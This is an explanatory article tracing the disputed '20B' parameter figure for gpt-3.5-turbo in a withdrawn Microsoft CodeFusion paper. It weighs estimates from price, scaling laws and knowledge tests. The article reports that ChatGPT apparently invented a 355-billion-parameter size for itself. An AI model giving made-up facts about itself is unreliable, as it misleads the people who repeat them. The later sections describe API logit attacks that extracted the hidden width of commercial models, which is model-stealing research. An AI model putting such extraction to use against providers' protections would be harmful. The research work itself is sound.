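# The withdrawn Microsoft CodeFusion paper and the claim that ChatGPT had 20 billion parameters

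## What the paper said, where the number came from and why it was withdrawn

On 26 October 2023, six Microsoft researchers posted a paper about CodeFusion, a small model that writes short computer programs, on arXiv, an open archive where scientists share papers before formal publication. A results table compared CodeFusion with several other systems and gave the size of each. It listed OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, as "20B", meaning 20 billion parameters. OpenAI had never published such a figure. Many readers took it for a leak, since Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and ran OpenAI's models in its own data centres. The researchers withdrew the paper four days after posting it. In a notice on its arXiv page, they explained that the number came from a press article and that they had no knowledge of their own to back it.

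A parameter is one of the numbers inside a model that training repeatedly adjusts to improve the model's predictions. A language model turns text into lists of numbers, combines those with its parameters by multiplying and adding, and produces a probability for each possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit in which models read and write and in which companies bill for their use. The number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size, with M for million, B for billion and T for trillion. It is also a rough guide to what a model costs to run, because every parameter must be held in memory and, in the standard design, is used in the calculation for every token. It is a much worse guide to quality, since a small model with better training can beat a larger one.

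OpenAI used to publish its models' parameter counts. GPT-3, which it introduced in May 2020, has 175 billion parameters. OpenAI gave no number for the next generation, GPT-3.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-3.5 might be a strong example of the efficiency potential*, a news report on the CodeFusion table. ChatGPT is a product, which OpenAI launched at the end of November 2022, and the model behind it has changed several times. The CodeFusion table names one of these models, gpt-3.5-turbo, which belongs to the GPT-3.5 family. OpenAI began selling it to developers on 1 March 2023 and also used it in the free version of ChatGPT.

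If the figure was right, OpenAI had built a better chatbot from a model about one ninth the size of GPT-3. The Decoder put the word "leak" in quotation marks but still reasoned from the number. It presumed that OpenAI had made GPT-3 faster and cheaper by distilling it, which means training a smaller model to imitate the output of a larger one.

### The CodeFusion table

*CodeFusion* (Singh, Cambronero and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that writes code using diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. Most language models that write code are auto-regressive, meaning they produce a program token by token, from start to finish, and cannot easily revise what they have already written. The paper compares this to a developer who may only ever change the last line. In CodeFusion, an encoder first turns the user's request into numbers. A denoiser then starts from random noise and,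 guided by the request, refines it over many steps into a numerical draft of the whole program. Every part of the draft can change during these steps. A decoder and a final classification step then convert the draft into code.

The denoiser and decoder were first trained on code alone, and then the whole system was trained on requests paired with matching programs. CodeFusion has 75 million parameters, which is tiny by 2023 standards.

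The researchers tested CodeFusion on three kinds of short program: Python code, commands in Bash (the command language of Linux systems), and Microsoft Excel rules that colour cells meeting some condition. For Python, they used a separate code model to score how closely the generated code resembled a reference answer. For Bash, they checked whether the command had the same template as the reference, and for Excel, whether the rule had the same effect when run. The table below gives the two relevant rows, with the score for each system's first suggestion.

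| System | Parameters listed | Python | Bash | Excel rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) | 20B | 80.6 | 66.1 | 70.8 |
| CodeFusion | 75M | 80.7 | 66.7 | 72.8 |

The same table lists GPT-3 at 175B, a figure OpenAI published. The layout does not show that the ChatGPT figure came from somewhere else.

The scores do not depend on the models' listed sizes. To grade ChatGPT, the researchers only had to send it requests and mark the programs it returned, which does not require knowing how large it is. The paper's claim about size also holds without the 20 billion figure. The abstract compares CodeFusion, which has 75 million parameters, with auto-regressive systems of 350 million to 175 billion. GPT-3 is the upper end of that range and 20 billion falls inside it, so removing the ChatGPT entry would not change the range.

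The paper also reports that CodeFusion pulls ahead when each system may offer three or five suggestions and only the best one counts. The paper attributes this to a better balance between variety and quality. It measures variety by counting distinct runs of tokens and by checking how much a system's suggestions differ from one another, and neither measure uses a parameter count.

The entry does change the comparison between those two rows. ChatGPT would be about 267 times the size of CodeFusion at 20 billion parameters and more than 2,300 times its size at 175 billion. The larger figure would have made CodeFusion look better, so there was no obvious advantage in using a low one. Somebody probably just looked up a number to fill the column.

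### The withdrawal

When a paper is withdrawn from arXiv, a notice replaces the current version, but earlier versions stay readable. On Hugging Face's page for *CodeFusion*, where developers had been wondering whether "20B" was a typo, one reader reported that the paper had just disappeared, asked for an archived copy, and then found one on archive.org. The comments also link to the first arXiv version, which is still available and still includes the "20B" figure.

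The arXiv record has three entries: the paper on 26 October, its withdrawal on 30 October and a revised notice on 1 November. The blogger SomeOddCodeGuy, who had puzzled for days over how gpt-3.5-turbo could be so much smaller than GPT-3, found the notice and copied its text into *Clearing up confusion*. According to the notice, the paper "contains inappropriately sourced conjecture of OpenAI's ChatGPT parameter count". The authors link to the article the number came from and acknowledge that they didn't cite it. They say they "relied solely on this article", had no direct knowledge of the figure and had not verified it, and that it "may lead to public confusion".

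The researchers admitted fairly fully where the number came from, but they did not say it was wrong. They couldn't have, because they didn't know the model's size. So the withdrawal is weak evidence against 20 billion. It does remove the original reason for believing the figure, which was that Microsoft researchers had written it down and might have known.

The article cited in the withdrawal notice appeared eight months before the paper and gives the same number for "ChatGPT", the name used in the table. The table could still be a genuine leak, but only if the researchers knew the true size and it matched a number already circulating in the press. This could happen if the press had received a real leak months earlier, but then the press report would be the thing to investigate, and the table would add almost no evidence. The notice alone doesn't rule out a leak, because a company that had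 accidentally revealed a real secret would also want the table removed and might be glad to have an article to blame.

### Where the 20 billion came from

The link in the notice leads to a Forbes article from February 2023, *Is Bigger Better?*, about how ChatGPT, GPT-3 and the coming GPT-4 relate to one another. According to the passage SomeOddCodeGuy quotes, ChatGPT has 20 billion parameters and GPT-3 has 175 billion. ChatGPT's smaller size is said to make it faster, and it is also described as more accurate in conversation, a combination that is good for business. Both sizes appear in brackets, as if they were common knowledge, though only GPT-3's was. The Japanese computer scientist Haruhiko Okumura (2023), in *GPT-3.5のパラメータ数の謎* ("The riddle of GPT-3.5's parameter count"), also traces the number to this article and concludes that the article's own basis is unknown.

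The date is also a problem. The Forbes sentence dates from February 2023, and gpt-3.5-turbo was not released until March, so the sentence can only have been about whatever model then ran ChatGPT. Singh and colleagues put the figure in a row labelled with the names of both the product and the model. The two models may have been the same, or nearly so, and OpenAI did later use gpt-3.5-turbo in the free ChatGPT, but nothing in the passage supports this. Even a well-sourced figure for the February ChatGPT would have needed some argument that it also applied to gpt-3.5-turbo.

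The technology site gHacks published the same two numbers. Its article *What is the difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3?* puts GPT-3 at "a whopping 175 billion parameters" and ChatGPT at 20 billion. The writer describes ChatGPT as a sensation since its launch "at the beginning of December" and does not mention GPT-4, which suggests the article dates from the winter of 2022–23. It is unclear whether gHacks or Forbes published the numbers first. One may have copied the other, or both may have copied a third party. Neither Okumura nor SomeOddCodeGuy names an earlier source.

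gHacks at least offers a reason for the difference: ChatGPT was made for conversation and trained on conversations, and so needs fewer parameters. As an explanation this does not work. The designers of a model fix the number of parameters when they lay out its architecture, and further training on chat data changes the values of those parameters without removing any. If OpenAI had taken the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 and taught it to chat, the result would have had 175 billion parameters. To arrive at 20 billion, OpenAI would have had to train a separate, smaller model or cut the large one down. It may have done so, but gHacks gives no sign of knowing that it did.

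At the time, a reader commented under the article to ask where the 20 billion came from, adding, "I cannot find a single thing to back it up." Most of what this reader had seen described ChatGPT as built on GPT-3, with a similar 175 billion parameters. The reader was right to ask, and CodeFusion should have checked where the number came from before including it in the column.

### The 355 billion figure

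A figure of 355 billion parameters for GPT-3.5 was also in circulation, and Okumura had started his inquiry because of it, months before the CodeFusion paper. He saw it in the July 2023 issue of the Japanese science magazine *Newton*, where a feature on ChatGPT included a chart of parameter counts by GPT version. Okumura searched for the figure and found it on many English and Japanese websites, none of which gave a source.

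When Okumura mentioned this on Twitter, someone pointed him to a web page dated 6 December 2022, a few days after ChatGPT's launch. The page reproduces a conversation in which ChatGPT says that GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and GPT-3.5 "a staggering 355 billion". The page's owner updated it in March 2023 and could have added the passage then, but Okumura found an archived copy from 5 February with the same words. The 355 billion figure appears to have first surfaced on this page, and Okumura thinks ChatGPT very likely made it up.

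That seems right, because a language model cannot measure its own size. What it writes about itself comes from its training text and any instructions its developer has added, and OpenAI had published no size for GPT-3.5 that the training text could have included. The answer was persuasive partly because it correctly gave GPT-3's size as 175 billion parameters.

Okumura also asked gpt-3.5-turbo the question ten times through OpenAI's API, with each reply cut off after ten tokens. None of the replies gave a number. Most began with an apology or "as an AI language model", and two started to say that there was no such thing. The model had evidently stopped answering the question by then, though the old answer was still spreading.

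At the end of May 2023 he wrote to *Newton* to ask what the chart was based on. The editors replied on 14 June that they had checked the figure against several sources, but that it had no official basis and they would correct it in any reprint. Checking several sources added no evidence if all of them had copied the figure from the same conversation.

In both cases, a publication that readers had reason to trust took an unsourced number from a web page and made it look like established fact. One was a science magazine and the other was a Microsoft research paper. The two figures also contradict each other, since one is nearly eighteen times the other. The figure that came from the chatbot makes GPT-3.5 twice as large as GPT-3, while the one in Forbes makes ChatGPT a fraction of GPT-3's size. Both could be true of different models, because GPT-3.5 is a family, but nobody who repeated either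 figure argued for that.

In May 2025 Okumura added a third candidate. A table near the start of *Prompt Engineering for LLMs*, a book published by O'Reilly, lists GPT-3.5 at 175 billion parameters, the same as GPT-3. Okumura thinks the figure may be credible because the book's authors helped to build GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on OpenAI's models. That may be right, but readers also trusted the CodeFusion table because of where its authors worked, and they were wrong to infer that those authors had access to the number. The book's figure would be more credible if the book explained how its authors knew it.

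### Publication

Singh and colleagues still published the paper in December 2023, in the proceedings of EMNLP, one of the main conferences on language technology, and presented it as a talk at the conference in Singapore. The published abstract gives the range of 350 million to 175 billion parameters in the same words as the October version.

On 2 November, the day after the revised notice, Microsoft created its own web page for the paper by Singh and colleagues, with a file whose name includes "Revised-CameraReady". (A camera-ready paper is the final version that authors send to a conference.) xdots (2023), a Korean blogger, looked at Microsoft's copy and reported on 8 November that the size column now read "Unknown" for ChatGPT.

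The same number also appears in at least one online directory of models, LLM Reference, whose *GPT-3.5 Turbo* page lists 20B parameters.

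## How readers judged the number from price, speed and performance

On 30 October 2023, the day Singh and colleagues withdrew their paper, a member of r/LocalLLaMA posted the table and asked what everyone thought "in case this is true". r/LocalLLaMA is a Reddit forum for people who run open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on their own computers. The poster said gpt-3.5-turbo was already beating all of these models, including Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 70B. A model with 20 billion parameters takes about 40 gigabytes of memory in the usual format and about 10 in a compressed one. If the table was right, a good Mac or graphics card could hold a model as capable as ChatGPT, although it was easy to assume that such a model was far too big to run at home. Open developers would then only have to catch up with OpenAI's data and training.

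Members disagreed about whether to believe the 20 billion figure. One thought that nobody could have found the "secret sauce" for such a good 20B model and that OpenAI had probably just compressed a larger one. Another, who used gpt-3.5-turbo for role play, thought it followed instructions too well for a small model, because it wrote about 150 words when asked for 150. Several who believed the figure pointed to Mistral 7B, a new open-weight model that seemed much better than expected for one with 7 billion parameters. The objection to this comparison was that gpt-3.5-turbo was older than much of the research behind the good small models. One member guessed that the researchers had confused GPT-3.5 with GPT-NeoX-20B, an open-weight model that does have 20 billion parameters.

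The news also spread in China. According to *A screenshot of a Microsoft paper* (2023), a report by the Chinese AI news outlet Xinzhiyuan, it reached the trending list of the question-and-answer site Zhihu, where more than 680,000 people viewed the discussion. Somebody had already changed the size of GPT-3.5 on Wikipedia to 20B. Some readers suspected that 20B was a typo for 120B or 200B. The report appeared on 31 October and doesn't mention the withdrawal.

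The Decoder concluded from the number that a model's size probably matters less than its data and training process. That may well be true, but the table supports it only if the entry for ChatGPT is correct.

### The suspicion of a cover-up

After SomeOddCodeGuy told r/LocalLLaMA about the withdrawal notice, one commenter called its explanation "ass-covering". The commenter argued that Microsoft's researchers surely knew the size of ChatGPT but could hardly admit that they had heard it from OpenAI's engineers over dinner, so they blamed an article instead.

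But Forbes had already published the number, so the researchers needed no inside knowledge to write it down, though that doesn't make it false. Working for Microsoft doesn't imply such knowledge either, since a company can run another firm's model in its data centres without telling its research staff how the model is built. The same commenter also suggested that Forbes had received a leak while OpenAI was preparing the new model, which is possible, but there is no evidence for it.

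The commenter also mentioned people who had estimated from gpt-3.5-turbo's speed and cost that it had about 20 billion parameters. Forbes can't have taken the number from estimates based on cost, because OpenAI announced the model's price only after the Forbes article appeared. The price is therefore separate evidence, and it fits the number rather well.

### Price and speed

OpenAI announced gpt-3.5-turbo in *Introducing APIs for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Whisper* at a price of $0.002 per thousand tokens, a tenth of what it charged for its earlier GPT-3.5 models. In *Introducing ChatGPT and Whisper APIs*, the software developer Simon Willison compared this with the price of the earlier model text-davinci-003, until then the most powerful of the GPT-3 line. If text-davinci-003 had 175 billion parameters and gpt-3.5-turbo had 20 billion, the older model was 8.75 times as large, close to the tenfold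 difference in price. In the thread *How many parameters does GPT-3.5 have?* on OpenAI's developer forum, a user who knew about the withdrawal still thought 20B "would make sense when you consider how cheap it is", and added that only OpenAI knew.

Price and speed are reasonable clues to the size of a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. If the model is smaller, the server reads fewer parameters from memory for each token, so the model is cheaper and faster to run. According to *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026), which cites a 2025 market analysis by Scher, the prices of dense models rise roughly in line with their parameter counts.

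The argument about gpt-3.5-turbo depends on several assumptions, though. The first is that text-davinci-003 had 175 billion parameters, one of the two numbers in the ratio. That is the size of GPT-3, but OpenAI counted text-davinci-003 among the GPT-3.5 models.

The inference from price also assumes that running each parameter cost the same in both models, which probably wasn't true. OpenAI attributed the low price to "a series of system-wide optimizations" that had cut the cost of ChatGPT by 90% since December. That cut would account for the whole price difference even if the models were the same size, though the optimisations could have included switching to a smaller model.

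A company can save money without shrinking a model by batching, which means processing many users' requests together so that each reading of the parameters serves all of them. Batching lowers the cost per token but makes each user wait longer. According to the same announcement, large customers could control this trade-off on machines reserved for them, where a higher load gets more work out of the hardware but slows each request. ChatGPT has enough users to fill large batches. Faster chips can also make a large model seem small to someone who judges it only by response time.

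Much of a mixture-of-experts model consists of blocks of parameters called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. The parameters used for a given token are called the active parameters. Memory has to hold all the experts, but the amount of calculation depends mostly on the active parameters. A mixture-of-experts model with far more than 20 billion parameters could therefore cost about as much to run as a dense 20B model.

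Finally, OpenAI could charge whatever it liked. Some members of r/LocalLLaMA thought Microsoft's money made OpenAI less concerned about its running costs, and a company trying to attract developers may accept little or no profit. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) studies companies that sell access to open-weight models, whose sizes are public. It finds that neither total nor active parameter counts are enough to explain the listed prices. Models with similar numbers of active parameters can have different prices, and many sellers stay close to the price set by the model's developer.

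The argument from price is weak because its result depends on which model it starts from. Starting from GPT-3 gives about 18 billion parameters for GPT-3.5. The Decoder reported that GPT-4 cost 15 times as much as GPT-3.5 and was rumoured to be a mixture-of-experts model with about 1.8 trillion parameters. If price simply followed total size, GPT-3.5 would then have about 120 billion. Both estimates also rely on a size that OpenAI had not confirmed for the model whose price is being compared.

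### Memory

Quantisation stores each parameter less precisely, in fewer bits, so the model takes up fewer gigabytes but has the same number of parameters. Some readers treated the size in gigabytes as if it were the number of parameters. One commenter on r/LocalLLaMA, for example, wrote that quantisation "effectively halves the number of parameters".

Storing parameters at lower precision greatly reduces the memory a model needs. A 175B model takes 350 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter but about 88 at 4 bits. A 70B model at 4 bits takes 35 gigabytes, less than the 40 that a 20B model needs at 16 bits. Memory use alone therefore couldn't show whether gpt-3.5-turbo was a 20B model or a larger one stored at lower precision.

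A commenter quoted someone who had helped turn GPT-3 into a product and who described compressing it to run on a single machine, "effectively a 10 to 20x reduction in footprint". Another commenter then offered one of the better guesses about the number's origin, that someone had heard about a tenfold reduction in bytes and mistaken it for a tenfold reduction in parameters. A tenth of GPT-3's 175 billion parameters is 17.5 billion, which a journalist might round to 20 billion. Nobody has connected the remark about compression with Forbes.

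### Epoch AI's estimates from price and speed

The research group Epoch AI has since turned the forum's reasoning into a systematic method. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) models the cost of serving a language model at a given speed. For each of many combinations of batch size and number of chips, it calculates how long a token takes and how much chip time it uses, then multiplies the chip time by an hourly rent. This gives a curve of the lowest possible cost at each speed. In the two cases where the researchers compared this with real services, the speeds were within a factor of two of the maximum, and the sellers' markups over chip rental also appeared to be below a factor of two.

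To estimate a model's unknown size, one calculates price and speed for several hypothetical models and looks for the one that fits the observed figures. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, did this at Epoch AI for GPT-4o, which OpenAI introduced in 2024. OpenAI served it at 100 to 150 tokens per second and charged $10 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for the original GPT-4. Erdil assumed that each chip rented for $3 per hour, calculated curves of price against speed for GPT-4 and scaled-down versions of it, and concluded that GPT-4o was probably about an eighth of GPT-4's size. That is around 200 billion parameters, though Erdil says the estimate "could easily be off by a factor of 2".

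This is much better than dividing one price by another, because it also uses speed and states its assumptions about hardware and markup. But the estimate of 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o also assumes that GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion, a figure The Decoder had called a rumour, and if that figure is wrong, so is the estimate. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, puts the uncertainty of such estimates at a factor of two or more, because outsiders have to guess the chips, batching, quantisation and software.

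Erdil gives no estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo. Even if an estimate of 20 billion were accurate to within a factor of two, the true parameter count could be anywhere from 10 to 40 billion. Such an estimate would be evidence against a dense model with 175 billion parameters, but it could not confirm the exact number in the table.

### The scaling-law calculation

The most careful argument in the r/LocalLLaMA thread used a scaling law, a formula that predicts how well a model will do from its size and the amount of text used to train it. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind had published the formula in 2022, in a paper usually called the Chinchilla paper:

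L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training text were. The second term shrinks as N grows and the third shrinks as D grows, so training a small model on more text can make up for its size.

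The commenter put in 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens for Llama 2 70B and got a loss of 1.921. Using 20 billion parameters and 13 trillion tokens for gpt-3.5-turbo gave 1.905. The smaller model had a slightly lower loss, and it also performed better in practice. But the 13 trillion figure came from a rumour about GPT-4, and the commenter openly assumed that OpenAI had used the same amount of text for gpt-3.5-turbo. There was no evidence for that.

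There is a further problem with the constants. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a figure in the paper and fitted the formula again. They found that the published constants don't describe these points well, for two reasons. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the constants for the main text, and their fitting program had stopped too early, as they later confirmed. With the new constants, the formula becomes:

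L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

The table gives the loss for the commenter's two models under three sets of constants: the published ones, the more exact values that Besiroglu and colleagues found in the Chinchilla paper's source file, and those from the new fit.

| Constants | Llama 2 70B, 2T tokens | 20B model, 13T tokens | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published, rounded | 1.921 | 1.905 | 20B |
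| Published, unrounded | 1.907 | 1.899 | 20B |
| New fit | 1.965 | 1.976 | Llama 2 70B |

Undoing the rounding halves the small model's lead, and the new fit reverses the order. In all three versions, going from 70 to 20 billion parameters adds about 0.045 to the loss, but the benefit of more text varies. Going from 2 to 13 trillion tokens lowers the loss by 0.060 with the rounded constants but only 0.033 with the new fit. A 20B model therefore needs about 7 trillion tokens to match Llama 2 70B's loss with the rounded constants, and about 43 trillion with the new fit.

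This is not evidence against 20 billion, because the differences are around a hundredth and all three versions apply the formula far outside the range of the experiments behind it, which used at most about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. The imaginary gpt-3.5-turbo has 650 training tokens for each parameter, while Chinchilla had about 20. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) shows that the formula's constants can change greatly with the range of ratios the experiments cover. For models trained on Wikipedia, the constant that corresponds to 406.4 was 239 with one set of training runs and more than 4 million with another. The formula also leaves out the quality of the training text and everything OpenAI did after the initial training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions.

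Another member of the forum used a rule of thumb that more training can make up for shrinking a model to about 32% of its original size, but not much further. For a 175B model, that gives 56 billion parameters. The person who made the scaling-law calculation replied that a model can be shrunk past this point, but that doing so takes a lot of extra training. The extra training can be worthwhile because a company pays for training once but pays to run the model for as long as it has users. Erdil later gave the same reason, along with distillation, for the smaller models that appeared after 2023. OpenAI therefore had a motive to build a small model, and by March 2023 it had enough users to justify one.

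### A later 20B model from OpenAI

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model of almost exactly the disputed size. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists the model at 20.9 billion parameters, of which 3.6 billion are active. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 32 experts in each block, and the router picks four for each token. OpenAI quantised the experts to 4.25 bits per parameter, which reduces the model from about 42 gigabytes to about 14, so it runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. Members of r/LocalLLaMA had been hoping for a model like this two years earlier.

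gpt-oss-20b is good at reasoning. Without tools and at its highest reasoning setting, it correctly answered 92.1% of the questions in the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students. OpenAI also reports 80.4% to 85.3% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of subjects, depending on how long the model may reason. *Is GPT-OSS Good?* (2025) reports only 69%, so different testers can get quite different results even on a standard test. OpenAI compares gpt-oss-20b with its 2025 reasoning models, not with gpt-3.5-turbo.

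Li tested gpt-3.5-turbo and gpt-oss-20b on the same factual questions, which range from the capital of Norway to the founding year of a small Indonesian college. gpt-3.5-turbo scored 62.2% and gpt-oss-20b scored 43.5%. Li argues that better training can fit more reasoning ability into the same number of parameters, but that a model has to store each unrelated fact somewhere. A commenter on r/LocalLLaMA had made a similar argument in 2023, saying that gpt-3.5-turbo knew so many facts and languages that it probably had more than 20 billion parameters.

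So a 20B model could later match ChatGPT at some things, and probably beat it easily at mathematics, without matching its knowledge. This is little evidence of what OpenAI could do in early 2023, because it trained gpt-oss-20b on text up to June 2024 and with techniques similar to those it used for o3, a much later reasoning model.

The difference in factual knowledge may be better evidence of gpt-3.5-turbo's size. Li tested 93 open-weight models of known size and found that each tenfold increase in parameters adds about 16 percentage points to a model's factual-knowledge score. On this curve, gpt-oss-20b's score corresponds to about 16 billion parameters, reasonably close to its actual size. The score of gpt-3.5-turbo corresponds to about 245 billion, with a 90% range from 77 to 785 billion. If gpt-3.5-turbo had 20 billion parameters, the curve would overestimate its size by a factor of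 twelve, while the worst overestimate Li mentions for a model of known size is sevenfold.

Another test of memory supports the table, which weakens what would otherwise be fairly strong evidence against it. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, asked models to continue short fragments from 37 famous texts, such as *Hamlet* and the Bible, and compared their success with that of 19 dense open-weight models. The resulting estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo is 17 billion parameters, very close to the Forbes figure. For dense models of known size, the estimates were always correct to within a factor of two. The method can greatly underestimate the size of mixture-of-experts models, and in one case it gave 198 billion for a model with a trillion parameters. Nikolić therefore uses the results for closed models only to set lower bounds, and the bound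 for gpt-3.5-turbo is 9 billion.

The two methods also disagree about OpenAI's other models. For GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, Li estimates 2.2 trillion parameters and Nikolić 122 billion. A mixture-of-experts design could explain part of the gap, because Li's test tracks total parameters fairly well while Nikolić's tends to underestimate them. A mixture-of-experts gpt-3.5-turbo with 80 or 90 billion parameters would just about fit both results. But both tests measured whatever OpenAI was serving under that name in 2026, and OpenAI had told developers on launch day that a new version would replace the first in April 2023.

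## What could be measured through the public interface

In March 2024, two research teams published a way to measure the hidden dimension of gpt-3.5-turbo by sending it requests. The hidden dimension, or width, is the length of the list of numbers a model uses internally to represent each token. It is related to the number of parameters but distinct from it, and OpenAI had published neither. One team took its measurements in February 2024, less than four months after the CodeFusion paper and about two years before the knowledge and memorisation tests of 2026.

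### Why the outputs reveal the width

At each step, a language model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, h. To choose the next token, it needs a score for every token in its vocabulary, which has over 100,000 entries in OpenAI's models. It gets the scores by multiplying h by a large table of parameters, W, which has one row for each token and one column for each number in h:

scores = W × h

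W stays the same from one request to the next and only h changes, so every set of scores is a mixture of the same columns of W, one for each number in h. However many outputs someone collects, their rank, meaning the number of independent directions they span, is therefore at most the length of h. For example, if a model had a vocabulary of three tokens and an h of just one number, all its outputs would lie on a single line in three-dimensional space. The model then converts the scores into probabilities, but this doesn't remove the restriction.

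The width can then be measured by collecting more outputs than the model could have dimensions and counting the independent directions among them. Rounding errors shift every output slightly, which makes the count a little imprecise. The researchers therefore calculated singular values, which measure how much the outputs vary along each direction, from most to least. These values should drop almost to zero after the last real direction, and the position of the drop gives the width.

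This method needs the complete scores, which OpenAI's interface did not return directly but both teams reconstructed. Unlike an estimate from price and speed, it doesn't depend on assumptions about chips, batching or profit.

### The estimate of 4,096

In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) first tested the method on open-weight models with widths from 512 to 1,024, and the drop came exactly at each model's width. Between 1 and 19 February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 outputs from version 0125 of gpt-3.5-turbo, and the drop came between positions 4,600 and 4,650.

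They treat 4,600 as an upper limit on the width because a faulty output, whether the fault lies in their code or OpenAI's, can only add directions to the collection. They guess that the true width is 4,096, or 2 to the power of 12, because developers traditionally choose powers of two. In that case, 504 corrupted outputs would be enough to raise the measured width to 4,600.

The upper limit is more convincing than the guess of 4,096. For a width of 4,096 to measure as 4,600, about one output in twelve would have to be corrupt, although the method had found the exact width of every open model. Models also don't always use powers of two. GPT-3 has a width of 12,288, and Meta's LLaMA models include widths of 5,120 and 6,656. These are all multiples of 512. So is 4,608, which falls inside the measured range and seems at least as good a guess as 4,096.

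Finlayson and colleagues also estimate gpt-3.5-turbo's size from its width. They think it probably has about 7 billion active parameters, because most known models with a width of 4,096 have around that many. With many more or fewer, the model would be unusually narrow or wide for its size, and such models often perform worse. They add that the total could be far higher if gpt-3.5-turbo is a mixture-of-experts model.

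### The measurement that OpenAI confirmed

A second team, mostly from Google DeepMind, independently found the same weakness. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) tested their method on six open-weight models with widths from 768 to 8,192. For five of them, the method gave the exact width or was off by one. For GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768, and the team found that the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

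OpenAI let the team try the method on five of its commercial models and confirmed that all five results were exactly right. Three were older models, namely ada, with a width of 1,024; babbage, with 2,048; and babbage-002, with 1,536. The other two were gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which cost about $200 to measure, and version 1106 of gpt-3.5-turbo, which cost about $800.

Carlini and colleagues withheld the widths of the two gpt-3.5-turbo models at OpenAI's request. They explain that publishing the widths of the three older models could do no harm because those models were no longer in service. They also deleted the data they had collected.

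This confirms that the method works on gpt-3.5-turbo, but not that the model's width is 4,096. OpenAI and some of the researchers know the width of version 1106, but none of them has said publicly whether the guess for version 0125 is close to that number.

OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the method or make it more expensive. Finlayson and colleagues had hoped that companies would leave it available, since customers could use it to notice when a company quietly replaced a model. Carlini and colleagues also show that a developer could disguise a model's width by adding meaningless extra dimensions, so any later measurement would be harder to trust. They made GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024.

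### From width to number of parameters

A standard language model is a stack of layers, each with two main blocks. The attention block, which combines information from different tokens, contains four square tables of parameters, each with width × width entries. The feed-forward block then processes each token separately. It expands the token's list of numbers to four times its length and shrinks it again, which takes two tables of 4 × width² entries each. Together that makes 12 × width² parameters per layer:

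parameters ≈ 12 × layers × width²

The formula leaves out the tables that turn tokens into numbers and back, which make up a small share of a large model. The formula works well for models with this standard design but can be far off for others, as the table below shows.

| Model | Design | Layers | Width | Size from formula | Actual size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | dense | 96 | 12,288 | 174B | 175B |
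| GPT-NeoX-20B | dense | 44 | 6,144 | 19.9B | 20.6B |
| GPT-3, 6.7B version | dense | 32 | 4,096 | 6.4B | 6.7B |
| Gemma 2 27B | dense | 46 | 4,608 | 11.7B | 27B |
| Mixtral 8x7B | mixture-of-experts | 32 | 4,096 | 6.4B | 47B |
| gpt-oss-20b | mixture-of-experts | 24 | 2,880 | 2.4B | 20.9B |

A standard dense model with a width of 4,096 would need about 99 layers to reach 20 billion parameters, more than GPT-3, which is three times as wide. At the upper limit of 4,650, it would still need 77 layers, while GPT-NeoX-20B has only 44 because it is wider. The measurement is therefore evidence against the CodeFusion figure if gpt-3.5-turbo is a standard dense model.

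The measured width is much stronger evidence against 175 billion parameters, the figure in the O'Reilly book. A standard dense model of that size would need at least 670 layers to stay within that width, and nobody would build a model that deep.

The case against a dense 20B model is weaker because developers can depart from the standard proportions. Google's Gemma 2 27B, released a few months after these measurements, is a dense model with a width of 4,608. It reaches 27 billion parameters because its feed-forward blocks are much larger than the formula assumes. A 20B model with similar proportions would easily fit the measurement of gpt-3.5-turbo. There is no sign that OpenAI built one, but the measured width doesn't rule it out.

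The width is an even weaker guide to the total size of a mixture-of-experts model, because a developer can add experts without changing the width. Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B has the same width and number of layers as the 6.7B version of GPT-3 but seven times as many parameters. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has the same width as gpt-oss-20b but more than five times as many parameters. So gpt-3.5-turbo could be a mixture-of-experts model with 20 billion parameters in total, or one with several times that number.

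The researchers measured version 0125, which OpenAI named after its date, 25 January 2024. Singh and colleagues had posted their table three months before that, so they must have tested an earlier version. Finlayson and colleagues point out that OpenAI was actively developing gpt-3.5-turbo while the cost of running it fell, so its size and design may have changed. If OpenAI had replaced a 20B model with a smaller one by January, the table could have been right in October and the February measurement would be the same.

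Version 1106 dates from 6 November 2023, less than two weeks after the paper. Its width would be better evidence about the model in the table, but it is one of the two numbers OpenAI asked Carlini and colleagues to withhold.

### Measuring knowledge instead

A company can restrict access to a model's scores, but it can't sell a model without letting customers read its answers. The knowledge test that gave about 245 billion parameters for gpt-3.5-turbo needs nothing else. Its premise, that stored facts take up parameters, has some experimental support. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found in controlled experiments that language models can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, even when quantised to 8 bits. (This is Yuanzhi Li, not Bojie Li, who designed the knowledge test.)

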